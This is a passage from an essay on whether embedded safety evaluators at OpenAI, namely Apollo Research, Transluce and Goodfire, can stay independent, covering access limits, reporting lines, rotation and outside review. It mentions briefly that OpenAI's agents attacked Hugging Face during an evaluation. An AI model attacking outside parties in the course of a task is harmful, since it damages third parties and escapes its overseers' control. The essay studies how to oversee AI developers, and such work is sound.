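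| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The visits are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week placement for its staff from early December, with a fuller assessment to follow in early 2027 on terms the two sides haven't settled. Both are much longer than the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site in total, after an initial two-day visit.

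Six weeks is little time for someone to start identifying with the host organisation. But Moore's auditors leaned towards a company after just reading that it had hired them, so a short posting isn't complete protection. Transluce has removed one ordinary motive for favouring OpenAI by refusing payment, and OpenAI covers only the computing, equipment and workspace.

OpenAI still controls what the assessors can see. It decides on Transluce's requests for further access and approves the staff Transluce sends. It may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, though not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An organisation that hopes for wider access has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. In Tirole's terms, access is a favour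 that the host can offer openly.

Transluce's agreement defends well against this by letting Transluce publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Publication discourages OpenAI from refusing access, because readers will wonder what it didn't want Transluce to see. Accountants can similarly qualify an audit opinion when a company denies them records. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

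The public will see less because OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential material, including evidence that supports their conclusions. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the agreement prevents it from publishing what it learns about that model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so Transluce may be unable to discuss the models that outsiders would most like to read about.

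The rules about conversations matter most for capture. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without this rule, an embedded engineer could naturally turn to outside assessors with a concern she had withheld from her own team. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a monitor keeps quiet when the people she might accuse can infer that she has spoken, and here Apollo would tell OpenAI directly.

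Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that if OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its findings. The rule guards against relying on a single employee who may be mistaken or have a grudge, but it works badly for matters of judgement. Apollo could check from the records that an engineer withdrew an objection, but not that she still privately thought the risk was too high.

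Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Messages from the week before a launch would be unusually useful for finding judgements that staff had withheld, because they can record what engineers thought before anyone asked them to justify it. But they would also contain a lot of private conversation, and employees might move their frankest remarks elsewhere if they knew outsiders were reading.

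Nobody seriously disputes that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. People disagree about where the programme is going. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He knows the work well but has a personal dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones makes a similar criticism, and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

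OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz thinks the company deserves credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but that it hasn't kept Altman's promise. If OpenAI still chooses whom the assessors may meet in Transluce's second assessment, after a successful trial, inexperience will be a weaker explanation for the restriction.

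Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent. It looks for faults on behalf of the researchers who train the models, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, so it presumably isn't desperate to please OpenAI. But like an embedded engineer, it could help OpenAI's researchers without being a good source of public criticism.

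### What a separate line, rotation and outside employment can do

A separate reporting line mainly protects people who still see a problem. It does much less for an engineer who has come to think that 5.5% is acceptable. The examiners Beim studied deferred to banks that had no control over the examiners' pay, so influences other than pay must matter too.

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Nicholas Caputo (2024) proposes a stronger version for AI companies, modeled on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve. He suggests that OpenAI protect members of its safety teams and its Safety Advisory Group from removal, have the board ratify their appointments, and pay for their work from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. The board got its information from groups whose members the chief executive ultimately chose, so it could have trouble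 learning about a risk he preferred to accept.

These protections would have helped someone like Segarra, who says she lost her job for refusing to change a finding. But the Federal Reserve's independence from the president didn't stop its examiners from deferring to banks. An AI company would have to protect safety staff from research and product leaders as well as from the chief executive, and a protected central team could still become friendly with all of them. Protection from removal also makes it harder to dismiss a poor safety engineer. Caputo concedes that his proposals would add friction and use resources the company could have spent on products.

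The host team may also trust Nadia less once she answers to Ruth. After Boeing reorganised the unit that approves designs for the FAA, some of its members and their colleagues became reluctant to discuss compliance with each other. In a product team, the first sign might be that Nadia hears about new features later. If she used to hear ten weeks before launch and now hears four weeks before, the separate reporting line has taken away six weeks when the feature was easy to change. The company could measure the delay from the dates on design documents and meeting invitations.

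Rotation helps against influences that build up slowly. It interrupts the exchange of favours that Tirole expected between people who work together for years, and it brings in someone who hasn't accepted 2.25%, 3% and 4.25%. It does little if people adjust to a new team quickly, as the garage records and the remark about three weeks suggest, because someone who copies a team's habits in the first month will do so at every posting. A newcomer may also treat the last accepted figure as normal, so Nadia's successor should receive the original 2% limit and the reasons for it before seeing what the team has accepted since.

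How often staff should rotate depends on how long the work takes to learn. Caputo saw the yearly rotation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as a weakness, because its members had little time to build institutional memory. Federal Reserve governors serve terms of up to 14 years to make it harder for a president to replace them, which is nearly the opposite of the reason for the NRC's limit. An AI company could combine these ideas by giving Nadia a secure job in the central safety function and moving her to a different product every two or three years.

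In the last month of Nadia's posting, when she will soon have less need of Paul's team, Ruth could also ask her to list everything she had let pass and would now raise. If serious problems regularly come up only in engineers' last month, the engineers were probably withholding them earlier. The list would miss anything Nadia no longer recognizes as a problem, which is a reason to have her successor rate the same launches independently.

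Outside employment removes more of the host's influence than a separate reporting line does. Apollo's staff don't need a promotion from OpenAI, but they do need its permission to see things, and they arrive late, stay a few months, and have no part in most early design decisions. OpenAI's terms limit the information that makes embedding worthwhile and leave the company some influence over the people it admits. Weak access could also give false comfort. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

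Outsiders are probably most useful for checking a sample of insiders' conclusions, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The outsiders would need to choose the sample themselves, since a company that picks the tests can leave out the ones it is unsure about.

Most of these claims about reporting lines rest on comparisons between organisations that differ in many other ways. An AI company with a dozen product teams could get better evidence by having the embedded safety engineers in half of them, chosen at random, report to the central safety function, and moving the rest six months later. During those six months, it could compare the objections that engineers file in each half, how many of them an outside engineer agrees with, and how early the engineers hear about new features. With twelve teams, the company could detect only large effects, but it would learn something about how much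 information the engineers lose as well as how much more candid they become.
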